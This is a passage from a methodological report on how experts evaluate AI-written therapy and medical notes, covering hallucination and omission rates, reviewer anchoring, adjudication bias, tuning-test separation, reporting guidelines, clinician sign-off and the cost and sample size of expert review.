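Reviewers in the same study looked for the transcript passage that supported each sentence of a note, then marked the sentence as correct, as a misinterpretation, or as having no source in the transcript. Two therapists checked each note independently. They found no error in 87.0% of the sentences in notes written by therapists, compared with 68.5% for Llama and 71.8% for Mistral.

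The reviewers also rated how faithful each note was to the session from 1 to 5, and both models' notes were rated better than the therapists'. The table compares the two methods for the therapists' and Mistral's notes.

| Section of the note | Therapists: sentences without error | Therapists: rating | Mistral: sentences without error | Mistral: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 92% | 4.64 | 98% | 4.87 |
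| Objective | 85% | 4.40 | 60% | 4.94 |
| Assessment | 85% | 4.57 | 85% | 4.90 |
| Plan | 78% | 4.13 | 44% | 4.88 |
| Whole note | 87% | 4.43 | 72% | 4.90 |

Mistral was slightly better than the therapists at restating what the client said. Its errors were concentrated in the objective and plan sections. The prompt may explain much of this, because it called for the client's appearance, behaviour and mood, which a written transcript hardly shows, and for short-term and long-term goals, which the conversation may not have covered. A model following such a prompt has to leave gaps or guess. One of Llama's notes described a client's "somewhat confrontational demeanor".

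Some of the errors in the plan section may be suggestions rather than false reports. Treating therapists can write a plan that includes intentions they never mentioned aloud. A model has no access to these intentions, so "explore the client's motivations" is its own proposal, even if a sensible one. A later reader of the clinical record could mistake the proposal for something the therapist and client had agreed.

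The sentence-by-sentence method was also more reliable. Krippendorff's alpha between the two reviewers was 0.62 for sentences and 0.18 for ratings. The gap may be partly because most ratings were close to 5, and alpha tends to be low when scores vary little. But the ratings were also imprecise. Two reviewers of the same note typically differed by about 0.9 points, nearly twice the difference between the average ratings for Mistral and the therapists.

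Shah and colleagues suspect that fluent writing led reviewers to overrate the models' accuracy. Reviewers may also have considered it harmless for a note to include a reasonable plan that was never mentioned in the session. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether reviewers knew who had written each note, so their expectations of therapists and models could also have influenced the ratings.

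#### Adding grades of severity

Asgari and colleagues asked their reviewers to grade each error, because counting faulty sentences alone would give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong diagnosis. They tried 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts and sequences of steps, on the same 25 medical consultations, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript for unsupported sentences, and the transcript against the note for omissions. They graded an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

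The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of them as major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and classed 286 of these omissions as major. The researchers emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% compared with 17%). But because omissions were much more common, there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, an average of about two for every three notes, so a clinic that checked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

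The two percentages are not directly comparable because one is a share of the note and the other is a share of the conversation. Conversations include greetings and repetition that do not belong in a note. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences were worth recording, the 1,712 omissions would be about 14% of those sentences.

The overall rates also combine good and bad set-ups. One set-up, in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Of the best two set-ups, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The researchers had refined their prompts on these same consultations, so results on new ones would probably be somewhat worse.

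Most of the researchers work for TORTUS, a company that sells note-writing software, and some of the prompts came from its product. They conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers. Their human figure comes from an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions in each doctor's note. Counting both major and minor omissions, their best set-ups had 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note. Both figures are below four, but different reviewers made the counts in the two studies and may have had different ideas of what a note should include. TORTUS describes the work as a case study of GPT-4 in early 2024 and expects newer models to make fewer errors.

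The rate of 1.47% is far below that in the therapy notes by Llama and Mistral, where roughly 30% of sentences were faulty. The models, prompts and definitions of error all differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from therapy being harder to summarise than a medical consultation. Rates also vary within medicine, where *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates.

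### Rating the note as a whole

Sentence-by-sentence checking is slow, and many trials of note-writing software use overall ratings instead. A common choice is the PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument), with which reviewers rate qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation from 1 to 5. Researchers often change the items to suit the software they are testing.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Australian hospital outpatient clinics that used eight of these qualities to assess notes. The software ran silently during appointments, and one senior clinician on the project team later compared its notes with the doctors' own. Across 18 pairs, the software's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.56, but the software's notes scored slightly lower on accuracy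 (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83).

The total score hides that difference because accuracy makes up only an eighth of it. Nearly three-quarters of the software's lead came from better organisation, thoroughness and brevity. A note that loses a point for a medication error can regain it with clearer headings. The clinician also rated how free the notes were of hallucinations, but that rating did not count toward the 40 points.

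The trial is weak evidence that the software was less accurate. The gap of 0.17 amounts to a total of three points across 18 notes, and one reviewer gave all the ratings. The reviewer also relied on a transcript from the same software, so they could have missed transcription errors. When the software was in regular use, 47% of the clinicians who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including false medications, allergies and blood pressure readings.

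In a larger medical comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested software from Suki, a company that employs some of them, on 97 visits. Two reviewers evaluated each note without being told who had written it. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of their evaluations of the software's notes and 20% of their evaluations of physicians' notes, but they preferred the software's note more often, by 47% to 39%. Only one physician in each of the five specialties wrote the comparison notes, so the preferences partly reflect how well those five people write.

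The 31% figure is a share of evaluations of whole notes, while the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found is a share of sentences, so the gap between them is less stark than it seems. If each sentence in a 29-sentence note had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. A clinician who signs one note at a time may find the rate per note more useful.

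The five clinicians who rated counselling summaries for Adhikary and colleagues also preferred a model in which they had found more hallucination. On average, they saw extensive hallucination in 11% of Mistral's 39 summaries and 5% of those by MentalBART, a smaller model. Yet they rated Mistral higher on all six qualities, including how well it would work in their own practice. The difference in hallucination is only about two summaries, so it is weak evidence of which model was more accurate, but it does show that a model can be rated higher without fabricating less. The clinicians gave even Mistral less than half of the available points for effectiveness, and the researchers considered none of the three models ready for clinical use.

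Therapists' approval of notes is even less informative about errors. In *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues (2026) studied notes written by a tool at their employer, the online therapy company Talkspace. Therapists rated only 6.5% of 466,139 notes, after editing and submitting them. They gave 98% of the rated notes a thumbs-up, and about half of the negative ratings cited inaccuracy. A therapist who had corrected a false statement could still reasonably have given the note a thumbs-up.

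### What condensed notes lose

Clinicians' comments give some idea of the omissions that ratings don't show. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, asked 13 psychologists and 18 physicians in Norway to rate a note from software they had used for about a month. Thoroughness scored lowest, at 3.9 out of 5, and comprehensibility highest, at 4.6. A few participants wrote that notes were incomplete or lacked biopsychosocial detail (how a patient's illness, state of mind and circumstances affect one another).

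One simulated patient in the Berlin psychiatric interviews had been unable to continue her economics studies and had given up her job as a waitress because of a depressive episode. The physician's report included both facts. The software's report omitted them, but said that she lived in a shared flat, often felt lonely and spoke to her family by telephone. These details fairly describe her isolation but don't show how depression had disrupted her life. The software's report also said she had been single for five to six years instead of months, because of an error in the transcript. The correct date would have placed the break-up near the start of her depressive episode.

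Doctors in the Australian trial found that some summaries left out the dates of events, and one said the software sometimes emphasised minor problems over more important ones. Misplaced emphasis is hard to count as an error because the summary may still be accurate in every sentence and cover every topic.

The psychiatrists Bokhari and colleagues interviewed approved of the software leaving out jokes and words of comfort, including those a psychiatrist had offered a crying patient, because they thought these did not belong in a clinical record. That is reasonable for a diagnostic consultation, but in psychotherapy the therapist's response to a crying client may be part of the treatment, and a supervisor would want to know about it.

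The therapy notes in the study by Shah and colleagues suggest that models often leave out what the therapist did. Therapists named the interventions used in the session in 12% of their notes, and the two models did so in 1% and 2% of theirs. All these figures are low. The prompt had not asked the models for interventions, so clearer instructions might help. In the invented session, the therapist answered the client with "Part of you hoped somebody would." A summary could report everything the client said correctly and still leave out this reply.

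## How an expert review is set up

The common forms of expert review differ mainly in what reviewers have already seen when they make their judgement, which partly determines what they find. For example, if a summary leaves out the therapist's reply, a reviewer who first listens to the session and notes what mattered will see the omission at once, but one who starts from the summary has little reason to look for the reply.

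### Five forms of review

In the most independent setup, an expert codes the session from the recording, without seeing the transcript or the model's answer. This tests the whole system, from the microphone to the label. In the invented session, the expert would hear whether the client said "It's fine" flatly or with relief. But when the expert and the model disagree, the comparison doesn't show which step caused the disagreement. The transcription software may have gotten a word wrong, the model may have misinterpreted a correct transcript, or the expert may have relied on a tone of voice that the model never received.

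Pillai and colleagues used blind coding from the transcript, which gives the expert and the model the same text. This method tests only how well the model interprets that text, so transcription errors go undetected. Researchers with enough resources can have one expert code the recordings and another code the transcripts of the same sessions. If these two experts disagree more than two experts who both code from the recordings, the transcripts have probably lost something important.

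In a third form of review, the expert rates a finished output without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, as the reviewers of medical notes did for Palm and colleagues. This tests whether the output is as good as a clinician's and prevents opinions about AI from affecting the rating, although reviewers may still recognise a model's notes by their length or phrasing. Researchers can check for this by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each note. A harder problem is that the output suggests an interpretation to the reviewer. Reading "feels rejected" makes the reviewer think of rejection, whether a person or a model wrote it.

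Experts who know they are reviewing a model's output usually judge whether it is acceptable. Acceptability is an easier standard to meet than agreement, because clinicians who interpret a session differently can approve the same cautious wording. Acceptance rates therefore tend to be higher than agreement rates, and they are misleading when presented as evidence that the model's interpretations match the experts' own.

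Sign-off is the least independent form of expert review, because the clinician who held the session starts from the model's draft. The clinician heard the session, so they can catch a misheard word that would fool someone reading the transcript. But they check the note from memory, often between appointments, and have good reason to finish quickly. Sign-off determines only whether one note is fit to file, so a clinic that treats the share of approved notes as the share of accurate ones will be misled.

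### How far a visible answer moves a judgement

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccines and local support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt using a list of 20 themes, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

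GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from unaided people. The same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The two models' labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either set matched the unaided people's labels. So if experts prepare a reference standard with one model's help, it would probably favour other models too.

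Anchoring also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Without GPT-4's suggestions, the crowdworkers found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. When they could see the suggestions, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second most common.

Telling people where the suggestions came from made little difference to how many they adopted. One group saw "Suggested tags", another saw "Suggested tags from AI", and a third found the suggested answers already highlighted. In all three groups, a majority adopted between 81% and 87% of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with the 40% that unaided people chose. Hiding whether an AI wrote a therapy note may do little to prevent anchoring, even if it prevents prejudice about AI.

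Experts, too, agree with a model more when they can see its labels. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels visible. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.44 unaided and 0.72 with the labels visible. One expert's kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. Differences between the interviews may explain some of this variation between experts. But on each of the four interviews, the expert who saw the labels agreed with GPT-4 more than the expert who did not.

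An earlier stage of the same study shows how a model's output can narrow what experts look for. Two of the experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and agreed on a joint list of 12. The other two worked without it and produced 27. Each expert had an assigned interview, so differences between the interviews may explain part of the gap. All four experts then combined their work into a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list.

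*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Two annotators marked which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to 40 short Polish texts. When they could see a model's labels, they agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80% of the time. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly but lengthened the work by about 50%, so the researchers showed the labels for the next 160 texts.

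That pilot is too small to rule out a moderate shift. In the published results, the annotators agreed slightly more with the model (0.82 and 0.80, on a measure equivalent to F1) than with each other (0.79). That pattern would appear if the annotators anchored on the same suggestions, but a good model could also produce it.

The time saved also varies by reviewer. The policy experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The crowdworkers were no faster with suggestions, although they had to answer an extra question about each set.

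A change towards the model's answer is sometimes a correction. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) concerns sentences in several languages that reveal something about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. Annotators labelled more than 10,000 items and were usually right when they applied a label, but an expert's later review found that they had often missed about half of the cases. The model's labels included some of these missed cases. The review concentrated on sentences where the model and the annotators disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how much the annotators missed overall.

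The annotators in that project saw the model's output only after recording their own answers. Supervisors of therapists could likewise score a session first, then see the model's score and evidence, and revise their own score if persuaded. The first scores measure agreement with the model, and the revisions show what the model's evidence added. Another expert can judge whether those revisions were improvements.

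The participants in these experiments were not therapists, who may be harder or easier to sway. Clinicians do not always accept the suggestions they are shown. The two in Antichi's study of defence mechanisms rejected 28 of the 49 labels that only the models had proposed.

### Valid reasoning and correct labels

Experts can approve a model's reasoning even when its labels rarely match the reference standard. Chen, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models*, tested models on the collection of messages to therapists that Sharma and colleagues later used. Before the model named a cognitive distortion, their prompts had it separate facts from thoughts, then give reasons for and against the thoughts, and then describe the underlying pattern of thinking.

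The researchers hired psychotherapy professionals to assess the model's reasoning for 100 messages. Two experts read each message, the prompts and the model's text, and rated every stage as comprehensive, partially good or invalid. They rated only 2 to 5% of GPT-4's reasoning invalid, depending on the stage. But the distortions GPT-4 identified across the test set had a weighted F1 score of only about 0.35 against existing expert labels.

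Both results can be right. The experts rated GPT-4's reasoning, which can be sensible even when the model chooses a category poorly. Human agreement on these messages was also low, so GPT-4 could choose a defensible distortion and still be marked wrong. Anchoring may also have contributed, because the experts read the model's reasoning without first writing their own. The published figures do not show how much each explanation contributed.

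The experts called 24.5% of the older ChatGPT model's arguments for and against the thoughts invalid, compared with 5% of GPT-4's. These ratings are useful evidence that GPT-4 reasoned better, but poor evidence about its labels, because the three stages hardly changed the labels. GPT-4's weighted F1 score was 0.339 without the stages and 0.346 with them, a smaller difference than the usual variation between runs.

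A stronger version of this review would ask experts to name the distortion before seeing the model's answer, and then to say whether that answer was also defensible. This would measure agreement and acceptance separately. Researchers could also include reasoning they had written to support a wrong label. If experts accepted 95% of the model's reasoning and 70% of the reasoning for wrong labels, the 95% would be much weaker evidence that the model's reasoning was sound.

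### Disagreements recounted as agreements

In their work on sorting transcripts, Mor Naim and colleagues changed some results after reading the model's explanations. Two graduate students decided whether each transcript came from an individual treatment session. Their instructions excluded couple and family sessions, peer support and case management. The model, Claude 3 Sonnet, was given a description of what happens in a treatment session but no list of exclusions. It could therefore class a couple's session as therapy while the students marked it "no", and both answers would be correct under their respective instructions.

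The researchers counted the result as an agreement when the model's explanation or summary clearly identified a couple or family session. This is reasonable in principle, because the students and the model had answered different questions, and the explanation contained the model's answer to the students' question.

Such recounting is unfair if researchers read the model's explanations only when there is a disagreement, because an explanation can also show that an apparent agreement was an error. In one case, the model classed a conversation as a session although its explanation described two professionals discussing several clients. Researchers should write the rule for recounting before they see the results, apply it to every transcript, and publish the figures from before and after. Here they could also have given the model the students' instructions and run it again.

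A few recounted transcripts can make a large difference in a small test. The published comparison covers the 44 transcripts on which the students agreed. The model matched them on 35, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. (The article's abstract gives 0.71 as the agreement between the model and experts, but in the results that figure is for the two students.) Nine of the 35 matches were transcripts that both the model and the students had counted as "no". The article does not give the number of recounted transcripts, but if three of those nine had originally been disagreements, kappa before the recount would have been about 0.34.

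The comparison also leaves out seven transcripts on which the students disagreed. Those were probably among the hardest, so the model's agreement with either student across all 51 transcripts may have been lower.

### Settling disagreements

Researchers can ask another expert to settle contested items, a step called adjudication, instead of leaving them out. Adjudication works well when two human raters disagree and neither has seen the model's answer, but it can distort the result when one side of the disagreement is the model being tested.

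Suppose a model and an expert agree on 80 of 100 utterances. An adjudicator reviews the other 20 and sides with the model on eight, so the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The review could not have lowered it, because nobody reviewed the 80 agreements. Deciding each case by coin toss would have raised it to 90% on average.

Reviewing some of the agreements corrects this. If the adjudicator checks 20 of the 80 and finds that the expert and the model were both wrong on two, then about eight of the 80 agreed answers are probably wrong. The model's estimated accuracy is then 72 + 8, or 80%, and the improvement disappears. The adjudicator should not know which answer came from the model, because knowing could sway the decision either way.

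Adjudicators' time is best spent on difficult material, and disagreement between models can help to find it. Nakamura and colleagues had subject specialists code some of their political texts. The specialists agreed with each other on 93% of the texts where the models largely agreed, but on only 60% of those where the models were divided. A clinic could send material that divides the models to another supervisor. Asking a model how sure it is may be less useful, since Claude gave its highest certainty rating to 92% of the transcripts it rated in the sorting study.

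Results need careful interpretation when researchers choose the sample according to the model's answers. In a blinded audit for *MATCHA* (2026), a study of Chinese social-media posts about mental health, reviewers checked 100 posts that a model had flagged as containing explicit evidence of a disorder and 100 that it had not. By majority decision, they found such evidence in 88% of the flagged posts. The figure was 95.8% on posts where the reviewers were unanimous, so leaving out contested items again improved the result.

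The study also reports that the model flagged 83% of the posts that contained evidence. This implies that reviewers found evidence in about 18 of the 100 unflagged posts, because 88 / (88 + 18) is 83%. The 83% applies to a sample in which half the posts are flagged. If a model left nine posts unflagged for every one it flagged, the same error rates would mean 162 missed posts for every 88 found, so the model would have found only 35%. Researchers who audit a rare label in therapy, such as talk of suicide, have to adjust for how seldom the model applies it in ordinary sessions.

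### Separate sessions for tuning and testing

In several studies of therapy labels, researchers refined their prompts on the same sessions they used for their results. To avoid this, researchers divide the sessions into a tuning set and a test set before they start. They use the tuning set to write the prompt, choose a model and select any examples. They open the test set only after they have settled everything else. If they then change the prompt because of the test results, the test set has become tuning material, and they need new sessions for a fair test.

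Testing the chosen set-up on sessions that weren't used to choose it matters more when many versions are tried. Suppose 45 set-ups are equally good, and chance moves each one's measured accuracy up or down with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If these errors are independent, the set-up with the highest score will look about four points more accurate than it really is. Testing it on new sessions removes this overestimate. The overestimate is usually smaller when all the set-ups rate the same sessions, as they did for Pillai and colleagues, because their errors are partly correlated.

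All of a client's sessions should go in the same set, either tuning or test. If the invented client's sessions were split between the two, researchers might learn from the tuning sessions that this client is usually hurt when saying "it's fine", and write a prompt that relies on this. The prompt would do well on the same client's test sessions, but less well with a client who says "it's fine" and means it. If a clinic wants to score therapists it has not studied before, each therapist's sessions should also stay in one set.

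The experts also need material to practise on. If two supervisors discuss difficult cases and rewrite the coding scheme, those cases belong in the tuning set, and the supervisors should then code the test sessions independently. Unpublished sessions are the safest test material, because a model may already have been trained on public ones. Chen, Lu and Wang acknowledge that GPT-4 might have been trained on their messages, which came from a public collection.

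### What TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to report

Readers can judge these choices only if the paper describes them. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for health research. Its 19 main items are divided into 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study.

Several items concern the experts. Where an assessment needs subjective judgement, authors should report the assessors' qualifications, their instructions and how closely they agreed. For labelled data, authors should add the coding rules with examples, the number of annotators and their experience, and the share of the data that more than one person labelled. If a paper on therapy sessions followed these items, readers could tell, for example, whether its raters and its model had received different instructions.

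Other items cover separating tuning from testing. Authors should describe the sources of their training, tuning and evaluation data separately, and report which data they used to develop their prompts. A separate checklist for abstracts includes an item on whether the evaluation data were held out during tuning.

Neither checklist has an item on whether the experts could see the model's answer when they made their judgements, which is surprising given the size of the anchoring effects. The original 2015 TRIPOD checklist, written for statistical prediction models, did include one on reporting any steps to blind the people who assessed outcomes. A study can therefore complete every item of TRIPOD-LLM and still leave readers unsure whether its experts coded independently or approved the model's answer. The assessors' instructions, which must be reported, may reveal this, but only if they mention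 it.

Gallifant and colleagues also state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. Researchers who tuned and tested a prompt on the same 30 sessions comply with it if they report having done so. The guideline is meant to change over time, with an expert panel meeting every three months to consider revisions, so an item on blinding could be added without a new guideline.

### Sign-off

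Once a clinic uses a model for routine notes, sign-off is often the only check most notes get. Some studies also treat sign-off as evidence of accuracy. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used note-writing software in medical consultations. To assess the notes' safety, the researchers had clinicians audit their own. The clinicians rated 87% of 494 notes as accurate (4 or 5 out of 5) and reported that 21% needed no editing.

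A clinician who overlooks an error while editing a note will overlook it again when rating the note, so the ratings count unnoticed errors as accurate text. The 494 notes were also fewer than 2% of the roughly 25,600 the software produced during the trial. The ratings show that most clinicians found the drafts usable and that about four in five drafts needed some correction, but they can't show how many errors remained after the corrections.

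#### How carefully people check

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, studied the use of similar software in social work. It interviewed 39 people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes the 39 as social workers, while CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation, says they included managers.

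According to CASCAIDr, some staff spent as much as an hour checking a draft, while others skimmed it in minutes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers took full responsibility for what the tools produced, but differed greatly in how reliable they thought the tools were and in what they understood by keeping a "human in the loop". Two authorities that both report professional review of every document could therefore mean very different things.

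Social Work Today reports that one social worker described an AI summary that recorded suicidal ideation when the person had expressed none. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) presents false reports of this kind as errors that social workers had caught. The case shows that review can stop a serious error from entering someone's record. It can't show how often review fails, because people can only describe the errors they noticed.

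The Ada Lovelace Institute also set out to learn how local authorities evaluate these tools, according to its project outline, *Transcribing trust*. It concluded that their approaches were "limited and light-touch", as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. If an authority does little testing of its own, the social worker's check has to catch almost every error. Therapists may check differently, since their notes, time pressures and legal duties differ from those of social workers.

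#### Legal duties to review

Some American states have laws that apply to AI-written therapy notes. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, passed in 2025, allows mental health providers to use AI for administrative work, including managing session notes, but requires them to check independently that the information the AI produces is accurate.

Illinois took a slightly different approach in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, also from 2025. The Act permits licensed professionals to use AI to prepare therapy notes if they keep full responsibility for the output. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent. The Act expressly requires a professional to review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation. For the rest of a note, it relies on the professional's responsibility. Many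 progress notes end with a plan, so the review requirement may in practice cover part of the note.

Neither law sets a minimum time for the review or requires the clinician to compare the note with the recording. A therapist in either state could read a draft in good faith, miss a false statement and sign it.

#### What sign-off leaves behind

Suppose 5% of a clinic's drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 60% of those. These rates are illustrative and do not come from a study. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 would contain a serious error. Clinicians would correct 30 and approve the other 20, so 2% of the notes in the record would contain a serious error.

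The clinic would see only the 30 corrections. Clinicians might have caught 75% of 40 drafts with serious errors, leaving 10 faulty notes in the record, or 30% of 100, leaving 70. The clinic can therefore tell little about the remaining errors from the number of corrections unless it also knows what share of errors its clinicians catch.

If clinicians come to trust a better model and read its drafts less carefully, errors in the filed notes fall by a smaller proportion than errors in the drafts. Suppose the share of drafts with a serious error fell from 5% to 1%, and the share of those that clinicians caught fell from 60% to 30%. The clinic would then file 7 faulty notes per 1,000 instead of 20, an improvement, but a smaller one than the fivefold drop in the model's errors.

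To estimate what share of faulty drafts clinicians catch, a second expert can check the same drafts against the recordings without seeing the clinicians' corrections. Suppose clinicians corrected serious errors in 30 of 1,000 drafts, and the expert finds serious errors in 35, including 21 of those 30. The expert has then found 70% of the faulty drafts that the clinicians caught. If the expert also found 70% of all the faulty drafts, there were 35 / 0.7, or 50, and the clinicians caught 60% of them.

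This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that an error one person misses is no harder for the other to find. But both are likely to catch a wrong medication and miss a subtle distortion, so the true number of faulty drafts is probably higher than the estimate. A clinic can avoid that assumption by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its clinicians find. However, clinicians who know they are being tested will probably read more closely than they do at the end of a full day, so the clinic would overestimate how many errors they usually catch.

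## What expert review costs and how many sessions it needs

A second expert who checks notes against recordings has to listen to the sessions, and coding them takes several times as long as listening. The time required kept samples small long before language models. Xiao and colleagues cite a trial of psychodynamic therapy and CBT in which researchers coded only 0.5% of the sessions.

### Hours of coding and training

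For motivational interviewing, Xiao and colleagues estimate that coding a 20-minute segment takes 85 minutes, including training, and cite a higher estimate of 90 to 120 minutes. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* reports up to two hours, after training and supervision that last three months on average. The 90-to-120-minute and two-hour figures both come from one 2005 study, so they are not independent estimates.

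According to *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, coders need more than 20 hours of training and then about two hours to code a 50-minute session. That is about 2.4 times the length of the session, compared with roughly four to six times for motivational interviewing. The Experiencing Scale takes less time because coders give only a typical and a peak score.

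*CACTI* (Glynn, Hallgren and colleagues, 2012) describes software that lets coders label recordings directly, without a transcript. For each hour of audio, coders spent 90 minutes dividing the speech into utterances and 75 minutes labelling them. The same laboratory had previously spent 480 to 600 minutes typing a transcript of each hour of audio. Speech recognition now does most of that typing, so a budget copied from an older study that paid for transcripts will be too high.

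In a small study, training can take longer than coding. Pirlott, Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues studied counselling sessions with firefighters about diet and exercise in *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* (2012). Two research assistants trained for about 80 hours over eight weeks, and coding each session then took three times its length. The researchers had recordings from 202 firefighters but chose 43, partly to stay within their budget. If the sessions averaged 45 minutes, coding one session per firefighter, and four of those sessions twice, took about 106 hours, compared with 160 hours of training if each assistant completed the full 80.

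People who already know the treatment need less preparation. In *Assessing mentalization in practice*, 17 experienced raters attended a workshop of about seven hours and rated two practice tapes before they began. Such raters usually cost more per hour than students, though. Costs also continue after training because coders leave or drift away from the agreed rules, as Xiao and colleagues point out. In *Pattern destabilization and emotional processing in cognitive therapy for personality disorders*, the raters met every week or two to review their disagreements. The researchers had the resources to code only every second session early in treatment and every fourth session later.

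Short excerpts can also take many hours to rate. Chen and colleagues had 27 students spend 15 to 17 hours each on rating, or 405 to 459 hours in total. This produced validation sets of at most 800 utterances and 200 longer segments, from a collection of more than 243,000 utterances.

### A budget for 50 sessions

Suppose a clinic wants two coders to rate 50 sessions of 50 minutes each on the Experiencing Scale. Each coder needs 20 hours for training and 100 hours for coding, so the two need 240 hours in total.

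The same sessions contain 2,500 minutes of talk. At 85 minutes of work per 20 minutes of talk, two coders of motivational interviewing would together need about 354 hours. At 120 minutes, they would need 500. The figures from Glynn and colleagues give a similar result. If one person divided the speech for both coders, the work would take about 167 hours, and 80 hours of training for each coder would raise the total to 327.

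Reviewers' pay varies more than their hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median salary of clinical and counselling psychologists at $100,580 in May 2025. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* lists the hourly equivalent as $48.36 and shows that a tenth of them earn $87 or more. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, reports that three experts with a background in psychology and at least a master's degree earned $45 an hour. Local research assistants earned about $25 to $30 an hour.

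Freelance clinicians can cost much more. Mercor's job listing *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor (AI Safety Benchmark Project)* offers $80 to $150 an hour for helping to build a test of how companion chatbots respond to adolescents. Coding therapy sessions is different work, so the rate is only a rough guide to its price.

| Hourly pay | Experiencing Scale, 240 hours | Motivational interviewing, 354 hours | Motivational interviewing, 500 hours |
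|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (research assistant) | $6,000 | $8,900 | $12,500 |
| $45 (expert annotator) | $10,800 | $15,900 | $22,500 |
| $48.36 (median psychologist) | $11,600 | $17,100 | $24,200 |
| $80 (freelance clinician, low end) | $19,200 | $28,300 | $40,000 |
| $150 (freelance clinician, high end) | $36,000 | $53,100 | $75,000 |

These amounts leave out meetings, project management and, for employees, benefits. *Implementation fidelity, student outcomes, and cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer strategies for Masters-level therapists*, a trial of therapist training in urban schools, calculated the cost of staff time by adding benefits to salary and assuming a working year of 1,920 hours. If benefits add 30% to the median psychologist's salary, this method gives about $68 an hour and raises the Experiencing Scale budget from $11,600 to $16,300.

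Older estimates can understate the cost. Glynn and colleagues calculated that their software had saved at least 7,500 hours and more than $60,000, which is about $8 an hour. A clinic that used psychologists would pay about six times as much per hour, before adjusting for inflation.

Using students as reviewers instead of licensed therapists is the obvious way to save money. In the study by Paunov and colleagues, supervised students rated CBT competence much as licensed therapists did. The budget also needs to cover their supervisor's time.

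Another option is to rate less of each session. The coders in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* listened to 15-minute samples and had about 20 minutes for each assessment. At that pace, two coders could each rate samples from the same 50 sessions in a combined total of about 33 hours, plus a combined 15 to 30 hours for training meetings. However, a 15-minute sample may not include the homework review or the end of the session. The coders' scores are also a fair standard for a model only if it rated the same 15 minutes.

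### Margins of error

Whether 50 sessions are enough depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose an expert and a model each decide whether a session meets a standard of competence, and they agree on 80% of a random sample. The margin of error, which is half the width of the 95% confidence interval, is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / number of sessions)

If the observed rate of agreement is 80% across 30 independent sessions, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. With 50 sessions the margin is 11 points, and with 200 it is about 6.

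Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sessions. Two coders would need 840 hours to rate 200 sessions on the Experiencing Scale, which would cost about $40,600 at the median psychologist's wage. The clinic would pay an extra $29,000 to reduce the margin from 11 points to 6.

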